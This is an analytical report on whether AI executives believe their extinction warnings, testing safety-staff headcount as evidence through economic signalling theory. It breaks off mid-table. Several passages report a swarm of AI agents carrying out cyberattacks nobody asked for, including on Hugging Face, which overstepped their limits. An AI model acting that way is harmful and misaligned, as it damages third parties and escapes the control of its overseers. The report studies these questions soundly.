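# Safety Headcount as Evidence That AI Executives Believe Their Risk Warnings

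## What have AI executives said, and what would count as sincerity?

Several people who run leading artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. Few listeners can assess the danger themselves, so their judgment of it depends heavily on whether they think the speaker means the warning. Critics say the warnings are marketing, or a bid for regulation that would suit the companies. Defenders often reply that the companies pay high salaries to researchers whose whole job is to prevent a catastrophe, and that nobody would spend that much on a danger they thought imaginary.

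This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Executives who warn of that risk are sincere if they believe the stated risk is real.

### The warnings

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Three of them ran frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario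 Amodei of Anthropic. Many of their senior staff also signed, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief technology officer and chief scientist, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Other signatories include Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

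The sentence contains no probability, date or promise. A company's whole leadership could sign it without changing anything the company does, so it is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that leaves the speaker no worse off if it is false than if it is true.

Altman had given a blunter warning earlier, telling a conference in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and adding that there would be great companies in the meantime. He said this years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, though he may have been joking. *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, a Capital Brief opinion piece that collects such remarks, says that if it was a joke, it was ill-advised.

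In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeats that figure alongside Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%. Amodei's phrase may include outcomes well short of extinction, so the 25% should not be read as the odds of everyone dying. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He also wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. SiliconANGLE (2026) highlighted his judgement that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

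The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people, and they began below executive level. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%. The words "really" and "earnestly" suggest that he expected disbelief, and Axios reported that many people took his post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

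On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on a computer by themselves) had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Hassabis called the direction "correct for meeting this critical moment", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Musk, who leads xAI, said "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why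 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Eleven days later Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Altman said that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" for the sake of the benefits, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Amodei said that, with poor management, "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole", a line that also appears in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) includes his next sentence, which said that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry for preventing these risks". He might have ​said both things sincerely or to promote his company. ABC News added that both companies had released new models in the week after their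 leaders first called for pacing.

In an interview that month, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. If he is right, executives' statements about those risks need some outside evidence to support them.

### Believing, acting and being right

People who argue about these warnings tend to run four claims together:

- The executive believes that the risk is real.
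- The executive ranks the risk above profit.
- The executive acts adequately on it.
- The executive is right about it.

The Journal also reported that Donald Trump calls the warnings a "hoax". A hoax is a deliberate falsehood, so calling them one implies both that the executives are wrong and that they don't believe what they say. But a warning can be mistaken and still sincere. And a sales director who repeats talk of extinction while privately thinking it silly would be insincere even if the catastrophe came.

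Whether an executive does enough about a risk is a separate question from whether they believe in it. In a second essay, dated 30 November 2026, Amodei offered that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to ease off the accelerator when he ought to stop the car. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was politer but also wanted far more, with many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Both objections would apply even to an executive who feared extinction every day but had chosen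 a bad plan.

Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", and in the second essay he says that it has at many points given up revenue or a chunk of its commercial lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. Even if the criticism is closer to the truth, it would not follow that Amodei disbelieves his own warnings, just as a person who keeps smoking can still believe that cigarettes kill. Believing in the danger can also be a reason to race towards it. Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, attributes to Amodei the view that powerful AI might destroy humanity, and that survival depends on his company building it before less responsible rivals do. A person can hold this view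 sincerely even if it seems convenient. Amodei has named the condition under which he would give it up, writing that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop".

Belief comes in degrees, so an executive can warn of a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still say, without contradiction, that they don't expect one. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An executive who says one in four in public but privately thinks one in a million is insincere, even though they believe there is some risk. The private estimate can differ somewhat from the public one, but it must be high enough that an honest person would issue the warning.

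Other claims matter here only as evidence of whether executives believe their warnings, and some are stronger evidence than others. If an executive gave up a large sum to make a model safer, and had nothing else to gain by it, the sacrifice would be hard to explain unless they believed the warnings. An executive who refused might not believe them, but might also believe them and be greedy, weak, or convinced that a rival would do worse. Evidence that the warnings are right is less direct evidence of belief. Companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out, so if those models give grounds for alarm, the people who see them first are likely to feel it. But this argument requires first establishing how dangerous AI is, which is much harder than finding out what a few executives think.

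### Who counts as safety staff

Whether safety headcount is evidence of executives' sincerity depends on what the safety staff do. "Safety" at an AI company covers jobs with little in common, and the example of the agents that attacked Hugging Face helps show how they differ.

After an incident like that one, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, would want to know what in the training had led the agents to attack strangers' computers, and how to train the tendency away. Interpretability researchers would examine the model's internal workings. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes interpretability as "the science of understanding what happens inside AI models". In practice, these researchers trace which patterns of internal activity go with which behaviour, hoping to catch an aim that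 does not show in the model's answers. Specialists in dangerous-capability testing would ask how much harm such a swarm could do if it tried. They give a model tasks related to, say, hacking or biological weapons to find out what it can do, ideally before anyone outside the company can use it.

Much of the remaining work resembles work done at a bank or a social network. Abuse-prevention staff look for customers who use a model for fraud or hacking, build filters to stop them, and close their accounts. Content moderators deal with violent or sexual material. Security engineers protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. They also build the isolated environments meant to contain agents during testing. Policy staff draft the company's own safety rules and talk to governments, and compliance staff make sure the company follows the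 law.

This report counts safety staff in two ways. The narrow count includes only employees who work full time on preventing catastrophic risk, for example on alignment, interpretability or dangerous-capability testing. The broad count adds people who work in content moderation, abuse prevention, security, policy and compliance. Employees are classified by their work rather than their department, so the narrow count includes an engineer on the abuse team who works full time on a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, but excludes a member of an alignment team who spends his time making a chatbot more polite. Neither count includes embedded evaluators, the outside assessors to whom Amodei proposes to give access like that of employees, because the company does not employ them.

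The defence depends heavily on which staff are counted. A company whose leaders did not believe in extinction risk would still need people to protect trade secrets and remove fraudsters, so its broad count might be impressive anyway.

### The argument from hiring

The argument appears in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The exchange followed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a social scientist with a background in national security recalls thinking, before reading the book, that talk of existential risk was "suspiciously aligned with the commercial incentives of AI executives". The reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares much more convincing because they seemed sincere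 and were proposing something that threatens technology companies' profits.

In the comments, an employee of a frontier developer asked what could have persuaded the reviewer that the worries inside the industry were sincere. One of the employee's suggestions was that the companies "most willing to take costly actions now", for instance to "hire lots of safety researchers", are "also the ones talking the most about catastrophic or existential risks". Amodei makes a similar point when he writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them, though he gives no figure there.

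Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety staff are expensive.
2. A company that did not believe in the risk would not pay for them.
3. Some companies do pay for them.
4. So the leaders of those companies believe what they say about the risk.

Each line of the argument needs more support than it usually gets. Whether safety staff are expensive depends on who is paying. A salary bill that a university department could not afford might be negligible for Anthropic, which, according to The Week, raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Some companies do pay for safety staff, however those staff are counted, but if most of them appear only in the broad count, that fact is not the evidence the argument needs.

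The argument depends mostly on the claim that a company just like OpenAI or Anthropic, but whose leaders privately thought the danger imaginary, would not pay for safety staff. Nobody can observe such a company, and a single good commercial reason to hire alignment researchers would refute the claim. The employee's own version of the argument is more careful than the numbered one because it compares companies. Even if every developer has some ordinary reason to keep safety staff, belief could still explain part of the difference if the companies that warn loudest keep far more of them than those that seldom mention extinction, and neither size nor products account for the gap. Making this comparison requires headcounts from both groups, counted the same way.

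The employee saw a problem with the last step, inferring what a company's leaders think from what the company pays for. The employee wrote that it is clear from the inside that the worries do not come from hype, but that the executives "still could be disingenuous in their expressed concern". In that case, the employee thought, they would be expressing concern to placate staff whose fears are real. Safety hiring done for that reason would be good evidence that the researchers believe in the danger and that their employer wants to keep them.

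## When does spending make a statement believable?

The argument from hiring depends on the premise that only a worried company would take on a large safety payroll. Economists and political scientists have worked out when such inferences hold, mostly by studying job applicants and states on the brink of war. Their main condition is that the act must have a larger net downside for someone who is pretending than for someone who means it. A high price alone does not meet that condition, since a $10 million advertising campaign costs the same whether or not the advertiser believes the slogan.

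### What talk can convey on its own

Talk can carry some information even when there is no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't, and a listener whose decision affects them both. In the model, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. The listener can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

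Suppose an executive privately puts the risk of catastrophe somewhere between 0 and 100%, and the public has no idea where. The public will be as worried as it thinks the risk warrants, but the executive wants it to be ten points more worried than the executive's own estimate would justify. The public can't rely on an exact figure, because an executive who thought the risk was 40% would say 50%, the public would learn to subtract ten, the executive would then say 60%, and so on.

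Two vague messages could still be believable. If "low" means a risk below 30% and "high" means a risk above it, the public responds with worry levels of 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An executive whose private estimate is exactly 30% would like a worry level of 40, which is equally far from both. Executives with lower estimates do better by saying "low", and those with higher estimates do better by saying "high", so the public learns something from the message. But if executives wanted the worry level to be 25 points above their private estimates instead of 10, they would do better by saying "high" whatever their estimates were, and the public would learn nothing from it.

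People who think AI executives profit from alarm, whatever the real risk, should therefore learn little from their warnings. They need a second channel in which misleading people is costly. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added such a channel to Sobel and Crawford's model and found that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the result comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. A safety payroll could be that second channel if using it to fake concern is expensive enough.

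### Spence's job market

The standard account of how a costly act can inform people comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. In its main example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education teaches nothing useful for the job, and each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much, counting effort and time as well as fees.

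Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays wages to match. Nobody will study more than *y\**, since the extra earns nothing, and nobody will stop partway. The choice is then between no education and exactly *y\**:

- A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so stays away if *y\** is more than 1.
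- A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so studies if *y\** is less than 2.

Any requirement between one and two units sorts the workers perfectly. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a more productive worker ends up with 1.25 by studying. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's belief is correct. Economists say the signal separates the two groups.

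A lower requirement can fail completely. Suppose that half the applicants are of each kind, and that the employer asks for 0.4 units, paying the average value of 1.5 to everyone who has them and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker now nets 1.1 by studying and only 1 otherwise, so the two groups pool, meaning that everybody studies and the employer can't tell them apart. Spence pointed out that a job market can settle on such a requirement and keep it indefinitely, even though it conveys no information. A safety team could be a similar requirement, which every frontier developer needs for governments and job candidates to take it seriously, whatever its leaders think about extinction.

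Spence also considered the case where education costs both groups the same. Everyone may still buy it, even if it is very expensive, but the employer cannot use it to tell which group a worker belongs to.

### The calculation for a safety team

The same reasoning applies to safety staff. The salaries and returns here are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose a safety employee costs a company $1.5 million a year and adds $0.5 million to the value of its products, perhaps by making a chatbot more reliable. Leaders who believe their own risk warnings value the reduction in risk at a further $0.8 million. Each employee then has a net cost of $0.2 million a year for these leaders and $1.0 million for leaders who only pretend to believe. Suppose also that being believed is worth $300 million a year to either kind of leader, through easier recruitment, friendlier regulators or a higher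 share price.

Leaders who only pretend to believe in the danger would spend up to $300 million to match a believer's safety team, which is enough for 300 people. Leaders who do believe in it would pay for as many as 1,500 people in order to be believed. A team of 400 therefore shows that the leaders believe in the danger, because pretenders would not fund one that large. A team of 200 is not evidence either way, since both groups would fund it.

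Now suppose each employee also adds $1.4 million in value to the company's products. The net cost to a company that is only pretending to believe its warnings falls to $0.1 million per employee, so it can afford to copy a team of up to 3,000. The team of 400, which was conclusive evidence before, is now worthless as evidence, even though the company pays the same salaries.

| Yearly product value of one employee | Net cost to a pretender | Net cost to a believer | Largest team a pretender would copy |
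|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.5m | $0.7m | 200 |
| $0.5m | $1.0m | $0.2m | 300 |
| $1.0m | $0.5m | None; gains $0.3m | 600 |
| $1.4m | $0.1m | None; gains $0.7m | 3,000 |
| $1.5m | None | None; gains $0.8m | No limit |

The believer is $0.8 million better off than the pretender in every row, but the evidence weakens because the pretender's own loss disappears. Spence allowed for this with education, writing that if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Safety staff are likewise weaker evidence of belief when they are commercially useful. A company that defends its safety spending to shareholders by saying that safe products sell better also gives the public a reason to discount that spending as evidence. The argument from hiring depends heavily on how much real safety work earns, which is an empirical question.

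The value of being believed matters just as much. If it were $3 billion a year, a pretender would copy a team of 3,000 even at the original net cost of $1.0 million a head. The value could easily be large, since a company selling $50 billion of shares would gain $500 million if a reputation for sincerity raised the price by only 1%. A threshold can also be too high for anyone to reach. Spence noted that a signal fails if no suitable level of it is available. If only 1,000 people in the world could do the work, no company could hire the 3,000 needed to prove its sincerity.

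The believer's $0.8 million figure depends on more than belief. The leaders must also care about the danger and think that the staff reduce it. An executive who sincerely expected a catastrophe but thought safety research was hopeless would put the figure near zero and make the same hiring decisions as a pretender.

Real companies don't have such sharp thresholds, because their leaders' beliefs vary in strength and their commercial positions differ. A safety team can therefore be weak but useful evidence of sincerity. Suppose that nine in ten companies whose leaders believe their warnings would have a team of 200, and that six in ten whose leaders are pretending would too. Someone who initially put the probability of sincerity at 50% should raise it to 60% after learning that a company has such a team.

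### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists use similar reasoning to ask when a state should believe a threat of war. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that states could make their commitments credible by tying their own hands, an idea that Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces to the 1950s. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared tying hands with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, and sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

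In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He admitted it was a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

Fearon's sunk costs come early and don't depend on what the sender does next, whereas his tied-hands costs come late and do. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, treated timing and dependence on the sender's later actions as separate differences, which gives four kinds of cost.

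| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping one's word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Installment | Later, often repeatedly | No | Running the base year after year |
| Reducible | At once | Yes; keeping one's word wins some of it back | Building shelters before a threatened war |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes; only breaking one's word brings it on | Making a public threat that voters expect a leader to carry out |

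Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Preparing existing airbases to hold nuclear weapons cost the United States $384 million, and Quek estimates that maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. An ally judging America's resolve would consider both, and the running costs would soon exceed the initial cost.

Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war without making victory more likely, and a country that has already borne part of a war's burden is more likely to be willing to fight it. Khrushchev received the report about the hospitals just before writing a letter that proposed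 a peaceful settlement, though other alarming intelligence arrived with it.

Quek then tested whether people find the four kinds of cost convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. Country X threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew. Each participant learned that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

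| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a threat no more convincing than no cost at all. Credibility ratings dipped slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs raised the ratings significantly compared with a costless threat. High installment costs did not (p = 0.147), although their ratings were higher than those for low installment costs by a margin that Quek calls marginally significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at each step, from none to low and from low to high.

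Comparing figures within each row is safer than comparing different kinds of cost. A cost of zero should mean the same thing for every kind, yet the average rating for a costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described it. The wording alone therefore shifted the average rating by more than a point, which is more than most of the costs did.

The participants were also ordinary members of the public judging imaginary countries, though professionals may not be very different. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how the legislators judged a country's resolve, as they did among the public.

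A larger limitation is that these experiments measure what convinces people, and people can be wrong. In an earlier set of experiments, where participants played the senders and receivers of threats, Quek found that senders were more likely to sink costs when they had been given strong resolve. The signal therefore contained real information, but receivers who saw it were no more likely to back down. So the public's reaction to safety headcounts doesn't determine whether they are good evidence.

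### What kind of cost is a payroll?

Salaries that a company has already paid are sunk costs, which its executives cannot recover, so a team that has worked for five years is a record of spending. Salaries the company will pay in the future are installment costs, and it announces these when it says it is building up a team.

Quek divides installment costs into two types. Some are irrevocable, such as the upkeep of a base that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain. Others last only if the sender keeps paying, so observers should discount them to account for the chance that it will stop. Safety salaries are of the second type, since a company can dismiss researchers and owe only severance pay.

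In the invented example, a team of 400 would cost a pretender $400 million net over a year, more than the $300 million it would gain from being believed. But if the whole reward arrived within three months, say through a sale of shares, the pretender could keep the team for those three months at a net cost of $100 million and then let it go. On the day of the sale, the pretender and the sincere company would have the same headcount, so it makes sense to ask how long a team has existed as well as how big it is.

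When a sender can stop paying installments, Quek's remedy is to tie the sender's hands as well. A payroll alone does not do this, because a company can dismiss safety researchers without penalty unless it has made a promise that somebody can enforce, or one that would lose it customers or staff if broken. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington have applied the four kinds of cost to AI companies, including costs that bind them more tightly than a payroll does.

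Most of the money that safety staff bring in does not make their salaries a reducible cost, the kind that did best in Quek's experiment. In that experiment, senders recover their costs by doing what they said they would do, so Country X recovers its outlay only if it goes to war. An AI company whose safety staff make its chatbot more reliable recovers part of their salaries whether or not its executives believe their warnings about extinction. Because companies whose executives are pretending also recover this money, pretending becomes cheaper, which is why the threshold rose from 300 to 3,000 when the product return went up.

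Part of a safety payroll may still be reducible in Quek's sense. A company that intends to test every model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it will need testers. By hiring them early, it pays in advance some of the cost of keeping its promise, just as a country does by building shelters. A company that never meant to delay a release for testing gets no such benefit. Such staff are therefore better evidence of belief than equally expensive staff whose work mainly improves the product.

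### How easily could a company fake it?

Instead of paying for real safety researchers, the pretender can give the title to people who already work there. Moving engineers from "product quality" to "safety" without changing what they do adds nothing to the company's costs, so the pretender could relabel every employee this way. Relabeling can inflate the broad count more easily than the narrow one, but it can inflate both if outsiders can see only job titles.

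In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. The paper gives the example of gazelles that leap high when they see a predator. The leap shows that they would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't easily imitate it. Another example is poisonous frogs, whose bright warning colours harmless frogs have evolved to copy. Rosenstock treats cost and fakeability as two views of the same thing, since either can deter fakers. It helps to separate them when judging a payroll, because a company may really have a large salary bill even though half the people on it do no safety work.

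The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in a 1970 book on how states manage their images. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals are easy to send, whereas indices are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". A safety team whose approval the company needs before it can train or release anything is close to an index, because the company could not get rid of it without changing how it builds models. A team that writes reports nobody has to read is closer to a signal, even if it is just as large and well paid.

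Spence borrowed Jervis's terms and gave them a slightly different meaning. He defined an index as something the person being judged cannot change, such as their age or past record. A company's past hiring is an index in this sense. If the company hired safety researchers before anyone outside was counting them, it cannot have done so to improve today's count.

Rosenstock describes how a signal loses its meaning once people can earn rewards for it without delivering what it stands for. The paper's example is a colonial government in India that paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. If journalists and investors begin to rank AI companies by the number of their safety staff, companies will have a reason to increase that number as cheaply as possible, and relabelling existing employees as safety staff costs very little.

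Rosenstock argues that intentions cannot be detected, and that we cannot tell an honest declaration of ethical commitment from one that merely says what customers and regulators want to hear, so it is better to look for signs of how a company will behave. This is sensible advice for regulators, who care mostly about behaviour, but it would be too strong to conclude that nothing can be learned about belief. The employer in Spence's model can't observe productivity before hiring either, but infers it from a choice that productive and unproductive people have different reasons to make.

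Spence noted that a person who gets an education need not think of it as signalling anything, and Rosenstock likewise says that a signal can be informative even if nobody produced it deliberately. Defenders of the executives therefore don't need to claim that companies hire safety researchers in order to be believed, and their case is stronger if companies hire them for other reasons. When nobody is watching, a pretender gains nothing from being believed and loses $1.0 million a year on each safety employee, so it will hire none. A believer might still hire some, because the first few researchers probably reduce the risk more than later ones do. If the risk reduction from each of the first fifty were worth $1.2 million to the believer, it would hire them even with no audience. A company that had quietly employed those fifty for years would be giving better evidence of its leaders' beliefs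 than a company that announced a team of 300.

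## What do the hype and regulatory capture explanations predict?

The pretenders in those calculations gained $300 million a year if the public believed them, whatever the source of the money. Critics of the AI companies have suggested that talk of extinction may advertise the product, bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or stop frightened employees from leaving. Each motive would lead a company to warn at different times, support different laws and hire different people, and much of this behavior is on the public record.

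### Danger as advertising

People have accused AI companies of using fear as publicity since at least 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in passable prose. OpenAI initially held back the full version, citing the risk of misuse, and released the program in stages. Critics said the company was making a modest program sound dangerous so that it would sound impressive.

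In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport named the practice "doom trolling" in June 2026. Anthropic had just published a report about AI systems that might come to improve themselves beyond human control. Newport compared this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He argued that companies that believe their own warnings should stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich their shareholders. His argument condemns the companies in both cases, but it doesn't help determine whether they believe their warnings.

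Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains why fear might sell. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes, and investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars need to think they are paying for something enormously powerful. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, does not accuse anyone of lying. He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that it helps the sale whether or not the speaker intends it to. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". An executive who has convinced himself that his product is dangerous is sincere when he warns about it. The advertising explanation is therefore an alternative to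 sincerity only in its stronger form, which holds that the executive knows the danger is imaginary.

A warning about an AI system's dangers may also advertise its abilities, since a system that could break into any computer would presumably also be a very good programmer. One of Newport's readers objected that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about grave risks and went to great lengths to hide them. If companies normally hide such risks, one that publicizes them looks honest. But warming the planet doesn't make petrol more attractive to drivers, so fossil fuel companies didn't have the same reason to publicize the danger.

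Other dangers make the product look worse. A bank that buys software wants it to be powerful, but also wants it to follow instructions. An executive who issues warnings only to advertise should therefore dwell on what the company's models could do in the wrong hands, and say little about whether the company can control them. But on 30 November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that an AI vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei's September essay is a weaker counterexample, because the disobedient agents it described belonged to OpenAI, and a warning about a competitor's product can make one's own look better.

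### Danger as a barrier to rivals

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng listed several incentives to raise alarm about AI. He wrote that companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alarm can also attract investors and easy attention, he wrote, and give people the chance to play the saviour. People may begin with mild statements, become more alarmist as they receive praise, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. Ng also said that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

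In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was to blame for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's second essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes him saying the proposed rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

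Fixed costs can keep competitors out. Suppose a rule required audits, outside evaluators and paperwork that cost any AI company $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, and half of revenue for a startup with $40 million. The large company might gladly pay if the rule drove a few hundred such startups out of the market.

Companies have also welcomed regulators before. Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), recalls that the airlines took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated them, and that in forty years it never approved a new major airline, or "trunk carrier". The Axios column argues for sincerity on the grounds that most businesses have fought limits on competition, while AI companies are now begging for them. Erickson's example weakens that argument, because an established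 company may have good reason to want such limits.

### Danger as a distraction, or as comfort for staff

Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says the press's obsession with an AI apocalypse misdirects attention from a problem he considers deadlier, which is that the agencies meant to protect the public no longer function. *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, a Croatian article in 24sata about an analysis in The Guardian, names some present harms that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from, such as sexualized deepfakes and the water and energy that data centres consume.

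The article also shows how the distraction could work. News coverage of the Hugging Face attack suggested that a model had gone rogue. Researchers later found that OpenAI had switched off the model's safety mechanisms, set it impossible tasks and run it 1,200 times. A company might well prefer that people talk about a rogue machine rather than its managers' decisions.

The employee who defended the hiring argument on LessWrong also offered the explanation that weakens it most, which is that executives might feign concern to placate researchers whose fear is real. Money has not been enough to keep some of those researchers. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. An executive who wants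 to keep people like them may have to convince them that the company shares their worries.

The same motive applies to recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz worries that candidates cite such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors an exaggerated idea of what recruits want. Those competitors might then hire safety researchers to reassure recruits who had exaggerated their concern.

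### The predictions

Each of the last four rows in the table below describes executives who do not believe their warnings and have a single motive for issuing them, though real executives may have several motives.

| Explanation | Which companies warn | When they warn | Which laws they support | Whom they hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Those whose leaders feared AI before they had a company | Early, and whenever new models give cause, even if it hurts sales | Laws that would slow their own work as well as their rivals' | Researchers on catastrophic risk, even when nobody is counting |
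| Advertising | Those that must persuade customers or investors of AI's future power | Before product launches, funding rounds and share sales | Vague ones, or none that bind | A few well-known safety researchers, and publicists |
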